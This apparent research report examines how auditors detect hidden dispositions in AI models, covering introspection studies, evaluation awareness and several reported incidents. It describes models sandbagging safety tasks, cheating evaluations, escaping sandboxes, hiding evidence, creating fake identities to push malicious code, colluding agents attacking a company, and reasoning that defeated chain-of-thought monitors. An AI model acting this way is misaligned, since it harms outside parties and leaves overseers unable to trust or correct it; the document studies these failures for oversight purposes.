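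The researchers confirmed the pattern by describing matched coding tasks as either safety research or work on capabilities. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capabilities work. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said the company had no evidence of a strategy, and suggested that the model found the tasks dubious but didn't want to refuse openly. The text contained faint signs of the disposition, since sessions in which Astra expressed even brief ethical doubt were more likely to go badly. But the researchers exposed it by comparing behaviour under the two descriptions, as paired prompts would expose the review assistant, and didn't need to read the model's reasoning.

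Optimising a model against any readout of its reasoning can make that readout less informative, so OpenAI tries not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning. In 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally graded them while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability in those models, though it couldn't exclude effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure of this kind would reduce monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have caused about releasing the models.

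### Asking the model

An auditor can question a model directly instead of waiting for it to reveal something while it works. In a personal note on the institute's May report, Taylor wrote that overseers can usually catch AI systems that deliberately misbehave, either by reading the chain of thought or because the systems admit it. Taylor said this may be "easy-mode" compared with what is coming. Researchers have already trained some models not to confess, and those models admitted to their planted behaviour in only 1% or 2% of replies.

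Those models were trained to conceal, but ordinary models' accounts of their own behavior aren't reliable either. In July 2026 the institute published a study of models that cheated in its evaluations. The models identified their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. In the most serious case, staff had accidentally set up a hacking test that was impossible to solve, and the model tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert.

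That fraction covers only the cheating that UK AISI detected. The institute used an automated monitor, which it refined several times to reduce false alarms, and it treats its counts as lower bounds. If the monitor was more likely to miss well-disguised cheating, the rate of frank answers across all cheating would be even lower.

A model that doesn't call its cheating wrong may be lying. It may also not regard what it did as cheating, since a shortcut through a badly designed test can look like a legitimate solution. Or it may have no access to the reasons for its behavior, so its answer is a guess based on the same transcript the auditor can read. The third possibility is the hardest to deal with because making the model more honest wouldn't solve it.

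Attribution graphs have shown a model guessing in this way. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel routes, one that estimated the size of the answer and another that worked out its last digit. When Anthropic's researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the one. The answer was right and the explanation was sincere, if that word applies to a model, but it described how people add rather than what the model had done.

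### Whether models have privileged access to themselves

Researchers who study introspection in language models ask whether a model can report anything about itself that an outsider with the same information could not work out, as a patient can when she tells her doctor she has a headache. They have reached different answers, largely because they have tested different things.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained Llama 3 70B to predict features of the answers it would give to new prompts, such as the second letter of the answer or which of two options it would pick. They also trained GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, on examples of Llama's behaviour and asked it to make the same predictions. Llama was right about 49% of the time and GPT-4o about 32%. After further training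 changed a model's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour more than the old.

The advantage disappeared on harder tasks, such as predicting a property of a long piece of writing. It can also be explained without introspection, because the same network makes the prediction and gives the answer, so the model may be silently working out the answer and then describing it. An auditor could still use these predictions to learn what the model would do in a situation she couldn't stage, though not why it would do it.

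*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) used a stricter comparison, with 21 open models. It tested grammar because researchers can measure a model's knowledge of grammar without asking the model. For example, if a model gives "the keys are" a higher probability than "the keys is", its internal knowledge favours the first. The researchers asked each model which sentence was better, then compared its replies with its own probabilities and with those of other models. A model's replies predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. The models answered well, but they seemed to be using knowledge of English that similar models share, without special access to their own internal knowledge.

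The choice of comparison model explains part of the disagreement. Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies, and Llama could beat GPT-4o at predicting Llama simply because the two models differ so much. Song and colleagues compared each model with very similar ones, which removes most of that advantage. But Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, while Song and colleagues tested models that had no such training. A model might have the ability to report on itself but never have learned to use it.

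In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether models could notice a change to their activations that no transcript could reveal. He found a direction in the activations for a concept, added it while the model was running, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the study, noticed and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to notice an injected thought.

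Adding the direction for a concept makes the model more likely to write the word, so naming the concept is weak evidence of introspection. Lindsey also found better evidence. The model sometimes said that something was unusual before it had written anything related to the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text. The effect was unreliable and depended on the injection's strength. The model missed injections that were too weak, and the concept seemed to dominate what it wrote when they were too strong.

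In a second experiment, more directly relevant to auditors, Lindsey made the model's answer begin with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to write that. Normally it answered that the word was an accident. When he had also added the "bread" direction to its earlier activations, it more often answered that it had meant to write the word, and made up a reason. The model was apparently checking what it had previously represented before it answered, which is a kind of access to its own states. But its report of what it had intended was false, because Lindsey had inserted both the word and the earlier representation of it.

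The three results are compatible if models have narrow, patchy access to some of their internal states and training can strengthen that access. None of them supports taking a model's word for why it acted as it did. The 20% detection rate measures how often a model can notice one kind of disturbance under good conditions, with concepts that a researcher injected at a chosen strength, so it isn't an estimate of how often a model's ordinary reports about itself are true.

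The evidence is more encouraging for lasting dispositions than for passing thoughts. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on examples in which it chose risky gambles over safe ones. The examples never used the word "risk" or described the pattern, but when the researchers asked the model about itself, it described its attitude to risk as bold. This is some reason to hope that the review assistant could report that it goes easy on certain people. The researchers also trained models to misbehave only when the prompt contained a particular cue. Those models could sometimes report that their behaviour depended on something unusual in the prompt, but they generally couldn't name the cue when asked directly.

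## What was seen in real frontier models and incidents

Betley and colleagues planted the cue that their models failed to name, so they knew what the models had left out. Nobody knows in advance what an audit of a commercial model should find. If an auditor detects a state in one, such as a suspicion that it is being tested, and her tool read it correctly, then the state was present in that run, but finding nothing doesn't show that the state was absent.

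Searches for incidents have the same limit. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In September it published an alignment assessment that added a fourth, from transcripts the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but a search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the researchers already knew about these four when they designed the search.

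### Assessing a model before release

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on its tests, with each major model. The alignment assessment starts with behaviour. For Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, researchers ran about 2,300 test sessions and scored them on roughly 30 measures, according to *Overview*, a summary of the card. When a behaviour worries researchers, they also examine the model's internals to explain it. They record the activations, decode them with features, lenses or natural language autoencoders, and sometimes alter them to see whether the behaviour changes.

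Early versions of Mythos Preview broke out of test environments and hid evidence of forbidden actions. Claw Times, a small news site, reports that features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding detection were active during these incidents. This counts against the idea that the model simply blundered, though such features may also respond to any text about hiding things. *Overview* reports that positive emotions inside the model made it deliberate less and act more impulsively, which would have been harder to guess from the transcripts.

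These assessments can still miss serious problems. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. After the incidents, researchers built simulated exercises that a model could solve only by exceeding the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8. Both results can be correct, because the June assessment covered situations the testers had thought of, and these did not include a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution.

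The June tests also gave Anthropic little warning when it chose between two versions of Mythos 5. It had trained one version partly on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it couldn't succeed. The version trained without those tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it more usable. The company now considers this choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misconduct.

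The newest card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the same model with different safeguards, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. Anthropic bases this rating on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research.

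In one test, researchers put Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. Most of the more than 1,800 scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But it expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. It may well have recognised these scenarios as tests, so its rate in real use could be different.

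The card also reports that Mythos 5.2 is better at concealment than earlier Claude models in several evaluations, especially when overseers can't see its reasoning. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report, quotes Anthropic's view that the model's absolute performance on new tests of covert action is still low enough to support safety claims that depend on detecting harmful actions. That argument relies on the tests having measured the model's full ability, and a model that suspects it is being tested might underperform. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk of misalignment is low, but complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides borderline cases by intuition.

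### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

Auditors can sometimes detect suspicion that a model doesn't state, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. To learn whether the suspicion affects behaviour, they have to remove it and run the test again. Anthropic did this in the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned earlier, before the model's release in 2025. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) gives the details from the system card.

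The researchers gave the model 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct. It never took the misaligned action, and in more than 80% of the scenarios it said it suspected a test. The researchers looked for directions in its activations that might represent this suspicion. They obtained some by comparing the model's activations on a sentence introducing a fictional scenario with those on a sentence introducing a real one.

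When the researchers steered the model away from these directions, it expressed suspicion less often. With some directions it also began to misbehave, in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios, though the rate was between 0% and 5% in most settings. Steering along random directions had neither effect, so the misconduct wasn't just caused by disturbing the model. Zero cases in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 3%, so the smaller increases could be chance. An increase to 8% or 9% is less likely to be chance, but the highest of several noisy results tends to be an overestimate.

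One interpretation is that the model behaved well only because it thought someone was checking. Anthropic prefers a more benign one, that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* compares this to people behaving better when they think someone cares. In Anthropic's favour, even at its worst the steered model misbehaved no more often than its predecessor, which did so about 11% of the time, so steering seems to have brought back an ordinary level of misconduct rather than revealed anything worse.

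A direction that separates "fictional" from "real" may also represent things other than suspicion of a test, such as how seriously the model takes the story. Random directions don't control for this because they have no particular meaning. A better control would be a direction with a clear meaning unrelated to tests.

Under either of the first two interpretations, the original score of zero underestimates misconduct in situations the model takes to be real. If the model only needs reminding of its principles, a reminder in its instructions should help. If it behaves well because it expects someone to check, it will misbehave where it thinks nobody is looking. The steering results can't be used to distinguish the two interpretations, because under both, misconduct should rise when the model's suspicion falls.

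The 2026 incidents complicate this further because suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. When Anthropic recreated the incidents in simulation, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was fake. A model may suspect that someone is grading its conduct, which gives it reason to be careful, or it may think that its environment is fake and nobody can get hurt. Researchers call both evaluation awareness, and a steering direction built from "fictional" and "real" could suppress both. In a model like Mythos 5, steering this way might reduce misconduct.

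### The simulation that wasn't

Mythos 5 was responsible for the most serious of Anthropic's four incidents. It was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Mythos 5 published a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then entered a security company's database using credentials leaked by one of those systems. In its chain of thought, it repeatedly described all this as a simulation.

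In July, Anthropic took those statements as evidence of what the model believed. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims from them. For the new assessment, researchers reread the chain of thought, interrupted the transcript at various points to ask the model questions, decoded its activations, and reran the model from edited versions of the transcript.

They also showed each tool result the model had received to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly treated only about 1% as such evidence. It treated 72% as part of a simulation and did not address whether the rest were real. The copies had the same weights, so Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but something in the context stopped it from doing so. Part of the explanation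 may be innocent, because the model had been told that it had no internet access and the copies had not been told this. A careful person given the same instructions would also have discounted some of the evidence, so the gap between 1% and 79% probably overstates the bias.

The model's answers to questions are harder to excuse. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the package, it almost never did, even though evidence that the internet was real had accumulated. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited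 its actions only 7% of the time.

The reruns tested whether the model's stated view of the internet affected its actions. Just before the model committed to its plan, researchers added evidence that the target was real. The share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of reruns. It abandoned its original route only when they inserted a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

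The model may also have tended to continue what it was already doing. When researchers reminded it which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that this tendency contributed to the biased reasoning. If so, the model could have misread the evidence without intending to deceive.

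### What the activations added

The text and the reruns show that Mythos 5 reasoned badly, but not whether it had doubts that it never expressed. Researchers looked for such doubts using natural language autoencoders and a simpler tool called the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

In sentences that described the environment as simulated, the template lens showed raised scores for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched comparison set. The autoencoder gave a stronger result. In 234 of the model's actions, the reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's explanations indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested this.

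Researchers also looked for signs of rationalisation in 2,430 answers in which the model described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated. Because autoencoders can produce unfounded explanations, they generated five sets of explanations for each answer and counted an answer only if at least three sets showed rationalisation at ten or more tokens. This left 103 answers, or 4%. Anthropic says an explanation such as "building a justification for continuing" may just describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation.

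The 19% may also reflect a judgement added by the autoencoder's verbalizer, which began as a copy of the model, since separate copies of Mythos 5 identified most of the evidence as real. One way to check would be to measure how often the autoencoder's output describes the environment as real when the model is working in a convincing simulation. If that rate were also close to 19%, the result would not be evidence of hidden doubt.

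Anthropic calls the white-box results inconclusive on their own, but says they weakly suggest that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal beliefs. Its researchers found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. The researchers trust the chain of thought and the model's answers most, because they have the most experience interpreting them. But both depend on the model reporting its reasons honestly, which the researchers doubted. The reruns seem a better basis for the finding of bias, because they compare what the model did under different conditions.

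### Other models, other reasons

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, broke into a third party's system after its practice target shut down. Unlike Mythos 5, it spent about 50,000 tokens investigating whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. In its reasoning, the model treated 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real system, while a separate copy of the model judged that 66% did. Each time researchers suggested that it had been biased, it at least partly agreed.

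The autoencoder's explanations of this model's reasoning consistently indicated rationalisation at one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real. The white-box analysis of its reasoning found no other sign that it was withholding doubts. Researchers also asked the model 300 times whether it would continue if it knew for certain that the target was real. It said no 225 times, but in 210 of those answers it carried on with the task, usually arguing that the target was simulated.

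Of those 210 answers, 10 showed stable signs of rationalisation. Researchers checked for the same signs in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped, and found none. This is the right kind of comparison, but the sample may have been too small. If it included only the 15 remaining answers, it would contain no cases about half the time even if the underlying rate were also 10 in 210.

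The model eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking it, but this was an unusually good outcome. When researchers reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it backed off only 5.5% of the time. Anyone who read only the original transcript might therefore overestimate how reliably it stops in this situation. When the researchers wrote into the model's reasoning that the target was real, it backed off every time.

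Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with almost the same name as the fictional target in its exercise. It wrote openly that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, so researchers didn't need to look for a hidden belief. In unedited reruns it acted against the company's system about 69% of the time, and evidence that the business was genuine and several years old made almost no difference. A notice prohibiting access cut the rate to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions were harmless browsing. An explicit instruction from the user cut the rate to zero. Opus 4.7's motive was clearer from its text and reruns than Mythos 5's was from its activations.

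### Mythos 5 in the UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in a cybersecurity challenge that it ran 122 times. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer did not accept it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling this "a severe form of dishonesty".

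The institute and Anthropic investigated separately and published their findings on 23 October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's experiments in simulated versions of the test. The institute gave the model a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would cause harm. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

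The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate didn't fall even when the summary of earlier work made clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. In Anthropic's experiments on the package incident, by contrast, one explicit line stopped the model from using its original route. The position of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest result the model had received, while the institute put the facts in the summary. Anthropic's reminders about permitted systems also lost much of their effect within three turns, which fits this explanation. But the two incidents differed in other ways too, and nobody has tested the explanation directly.

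The institute calls the model's reasoning "motivated". Its invalid arguments always concluded that the targets were simulated, whereas careless mistakes would sometimes have led to the conclusion that they were real. This pattern is good evidence of bias, but a habit learned in training could also produce it. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may favour that conclusion whenever they are unsure.

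Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that in Anthropic's own analysis, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. Replays can't settle this, because a model that recognises a test may recognise a replay too. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, since that statement may be part of the faulty reasoning.

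### A model nobody could question

Investigators had less information about the largest incident of 2026. In July, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity benchmark on agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

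The investigators relied mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought. METR doesn't list activations among its main sources. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and found that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" never appear. He also quotes METR's statement that it could not query the main model involved, an internal research system, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators therefore couldn't ask that model questions or rerun it with different evidence, as Anthropic had done with Mythos 5.

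They still concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The circumstances support this. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they already had a way to produce the expected answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

That belief also gave the agents a reason to care what their transcripts showed. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, parts of the record didn't match what the agent had done. These mismatches were all small, but Henry notes that METR couldn't rule out having missed better-disguised ones. The messages provided a partial check, since an agent that wanted help from others had a practical reason to tell them what it was doing. Activations recorded by OpenAI would have been a better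 check because the agents didn't write them.

The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. The data also lacked a small fraction of the relevant messages and activity. METR calls its answers preliminary.

OpenAI claims, in a report that Henry quotes, that its usual chain-of-thought monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. Anthropic's tests show that such monitoring can fail when the reasoning is biased. One Anthropic monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but about 1% when it could, because the reasoning described everything as simulated.

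### The cases compared

| Case | Evidence available | Question | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 before release | Test behaviour, stated suspicion, steering | Does good behaviour depend on suspecting a test? | Partly; misconduct rose from 0% to at most 8–9% | Effect fairly clear, cause disputed |
| Mythos 5.2 before release | Tests, monitoring, transcripts, interpretability | How great is the risk of unsafe behaviour? | Low | Limited by the model's frequent suspicion of tests |
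| Mythos 5 and the malicious package | Reasoning, questions, reruns, activations | Did it believe it was in a simulation? | Its reasoning was biased, and its stated belief perhaps not genuine | Bias well supported; activations only weakly suggestive |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Reasoning, questions, reruns, activations | Why did it attack outside systems? | It interpreted evidence in favour of continuing | Bias well supported; activations only weakly suggestive |
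| Opus 4.7 | Reasoning, questions, reruns | Why did it attack a company it knew was real? | It assumed it had permission | Well supported by reruns |
| Mythos 5 in UK AISI's test | Reasoning, questions, simulated versions of the test | Does knowing that people are real stop it? | Often not | Similar results in other developers' models |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Messages, transcripts | What did they do, and why? | They mainly wanted to understand the scorer | Preliminary; some records unreliable |

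Except for Sonnet 4.5, the firmest answers about motive came from changing what a model read and running the model again. This requires access to the model, though not necessarily to its activations, and an incident or at least a suspicion to start from. The assistant that goes easy on veterans' business plans would not set off a security alert, so nobody would have a transcript to rerun.

After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigations of such cases. According to The Decoder, METR said a full investigation should cover whether the agent would have done something worse in different circumstances and whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct. Anthropic could investigate both questions for Mythos 5, though it found no single cause in the training. For OpenAI's internal model, investigators couldn't test the first question while the model was unavailable,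 however carefully they read the transcripts.

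## What outside auditors are given to look at

METR's investigators couldn't run the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, so no decoding tool would have helped them question it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026) add that the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. These limits came from an agreement between two organisations, not from the difficulty of reading neural networks.

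An auditor can fail because nobody knows how to interpret the material she has, or because she hasn't been given the material she needs. If the review assistant's softness towards veterans is spread across its weights, the developer's own researchers can't read it there either, so giving an outsider the weights may not help her much. But the raters' scores are ordinary records, and anyone who sorted them by whether the user mentioned military service could see that harsh replies to veterans had scored lower. A contract or a law could give an outside auditor these scores without waiting for the research needed to make the weights easier to read.

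### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues made an early case in 2024 that querying a model is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor who has the weights can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a prompt would make a bad answer more likely.

| What the auditor receives | What she can do with it | What it could reveal about the review assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Send paired prompts | The softness, if she thinks of veterans |
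| Written reasoning | Read the reasons the model writes down | A link to military service, if the model writes one |
| Activations | Use probes, lenses and autoencoders | A signal for veterans that precedes the praise |
| Weights | Steer or retrain the model, and search for prompts automatically | Whether the praise stops when she removes that signal |
| Training data | Search for whatever taught the behaviour | Lower scores for harsh replies to veterans |
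| Staff and internal records | Ask about complaints, earlier tests and decisions | Whether anyone noticed the pattern and let it pass |

The raters' scores alone would help an auditor explain the softness more than the weights alone would, though policy papers often rank these levels of access from shallow to deep. The teams in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game also relied heavily on training data. The details of each level matter because "written reasoning" may mean the raw text or a summary, and "activations" may mean recordings from prompts the developer chose or the freedom to run new ones.

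### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure the value of access compared with other resources. In their experiments, the auditor is a probe, a small neural network that learns from examples with known answers. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how many parameters it contained. They trained a new probe for each combination and recorded its score. A line through all the combinations with the same score shows how much of one resource makes up for a shortage of another.

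Access to a classifier's layers helped little in measuring unfairness. The probe had to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes. For reasonably large probes, raising the number of queries per estimate from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Giving the probe access to the classifier's layers cut it by 0.01 to 0.03.

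This makes sense because the gap depends only on the classifier's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it without knowing how the classifier decides. If the classifier approves about half the people in each group, her estimate will typically be off by about 0.1 if she checks 50 people per group, and by about 0.01 if she checks 5,000.

Access mattered much more when the developer might be cheating. In this task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the classifier's response to a different input, chosen to give the opposite verdict with equal confidence. A probe given only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, regardless of its size or number of queries. Adding the raw score behind each answer raised the probe's chance of ranking a manipulated response above an honest one by an average of eight percentage points. Access to the layer nearest the output added six more points, the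 middle layer almost none, and the layer nearest the input another five.

An auditor of a commercial model may worry that the developer is sending her queries to a better-behaved version. Giving her the model's activations helps because the developer would then have to forge many consistent numbers instead of one answer. Goyal and colleagues point out that catching such a forgery would still take a capable probe and many samples.

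One study tested lie detection on four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, using transcripts from Liars' Bench in which the model was instructed to deceive. Given 3,000 transcripts but no access to the model's layers, a probe ranked a lie above an honest reply 90% of the time on average. Given one layer and only 100 transcripts, it did so 92% of the time. Seeing one layer therefore helped more than having thirty times as many transcripts, and each further layer added a percentage point or less. The best results, about 98%, required both one layer and 3,000 transcripts.

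The models behind these averages differed widely. Using only the reply's text, the probe scored 91% on Gemma and 78% on Mistral. Mistral was also the exception to the general pattern, because extra data could make up for the missing layers. A regulator who set a minimum level of access after testing one model could easily set it wrong for another.

These figures also cover only the kind of lie the probe was trained on. With full access and the most data, its score fell from 99% to 67% on other kinds, such as denying knowledge to a user who states a harmful purpose. On one kind, in which the model picks a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Extra transcripts tended to lower these scores slightly. The probes may have learned to recognise signs of the instruction to deceive, which would not help with lies that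 arise in other ways.

The study's probes could read the model's activations, but they couldn't steer the model, retrain it or search its training data, so the results give little indication of what those kinds of access would add.

### When predictions were enough

An auditor who can query a simple system freely may gain nothing from seeing its weights. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with a type of brain haemorrhage, and planted relationships in the data for an auditor to find. The main auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could write code that used the network's weights in some runs, while in others its code could only request predictions.

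When Astra could run code, it recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs that had one and raised no false alarms in the 21 runs that had none. It was as accurate with predictions alone as with the weights. The weights were much less useful when Astra could not run code and had to read them as numbers in its prompt. It then became unreliable on networks with 3,457 weights.

One network was trained on data with a fault that hospital records could plausibly have. The data under-recorded deaths among women farmers over 65, about 4% of the patients, so the network underestimated their risk. Astra fitted a simpler model, in which each characteristic adds its own amount to the risk, and searched for groups where the two models' predictions differed. It found the right group in all six runs, three with access to the network's weights and three without. It raised only one false alarm on a network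 trained on sound records, in a run with access to the weights.

A short program also found the group from predictions alone, in under a second, although it put the age boundary at 70. Astra had to design its own search, but Liu and Yang wrote the program knowing what form the fault took, so its success doesn't show that it would find an unexpected fault.

This helps a hospital that buys such a model, because the vendor could allow a thorough audit without disclosing the weights. Astra needed the weights only to repair the network, which was also the task it performed worst at.

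### Internal evidence in an audit report

Showing an auditor a model's internals can make the audit report worse. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model write 600 reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies, varying the supporting evidence but not the passages or marking scheme. Some evidence packages contained notes and quotations from the passage. Others contained the output of interpretability tools, such as sparse autoencoder features, applied to another small model as it processed the passage. A control package contained internal evidence from the wrong passage, and the report writer wasn't told about the mismatch.

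Human reviewers scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5. A higher score is better except for misuse of evidence.

| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

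The comparison puts internal evidence at a disadvantage. The reports were about what a policy said, and another model's activations add little to that. Reports based only on notes also had no internal evidence to misuse, so they were almost certain to score 1.00. Combining notes with internal evidence looks promising, but that package was also the largest, and Yoo doesn't claim to know which difference helped.

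Reports written from mismatched evidence cited about ten items each, almost as many as those written from the genuine internal evidence. Of the 60 reports written from mismatched evidence, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse, because the language model interpreted the passage correctly and then supported its conclusions with irrelevant material. Only three of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. A regulator who checked only whether the conclusions were sensible would have accepted most of them. Auditors can guard against this by repeating part of an audit with evidence from the wrong case and checking whether the report changes.

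### From small models to frontier systems

The fairness result follows from the definition of the gap, so it should hold for a model of any size, including frontier models, provided the model treats the auditor as it treats everyone else. Size alone is no reason to expect a frontier model's lies to be easier to catch. The lie probes failed on unfamiliar lies in models with up to 72 billion parameters, and other detectors had already missed certain kinds of lie in Liars' Bench.

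The clinical result is the least likely to carry over. The largest network had 20 inputs and 38,401 weights, and Llama 3.3 70B is nearly two million times as large. Twenty inputs form only 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so a program can check them all. The review assistant's users write in ordinary language, and military service is one of countless things they might mention. If they instead filled in a form with a box for military service, a search like Astra's would probably find the assistant's favouritism quickly. The clinical networks also couldn't recognise an audit and behave differently during it.

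Yoo's reports came from a model with 7 billion parameters, and a more capable model might notice that its evidence belonged to another case. But the investigator agents in AuditBench also misread or ignored good evidence, so a developer shouldn't assume that a stronger auditor will use internal evidence well.

### What laws ask for and what tests can establish

Governments increasingly want evidence about the properties of frontier models that are hardest to test, such as whether a model has hidden objectives or would help bring about a loss of human control. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that many laws and guidelines assume a kind of verification that doesn't yet exist. Most of the evidence accepted under them comes from behavioural tests and company documents. A model that hides an objective during testing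 leaves the same record as one that never had it, so passing the tests cannot establish that the objective is absent.

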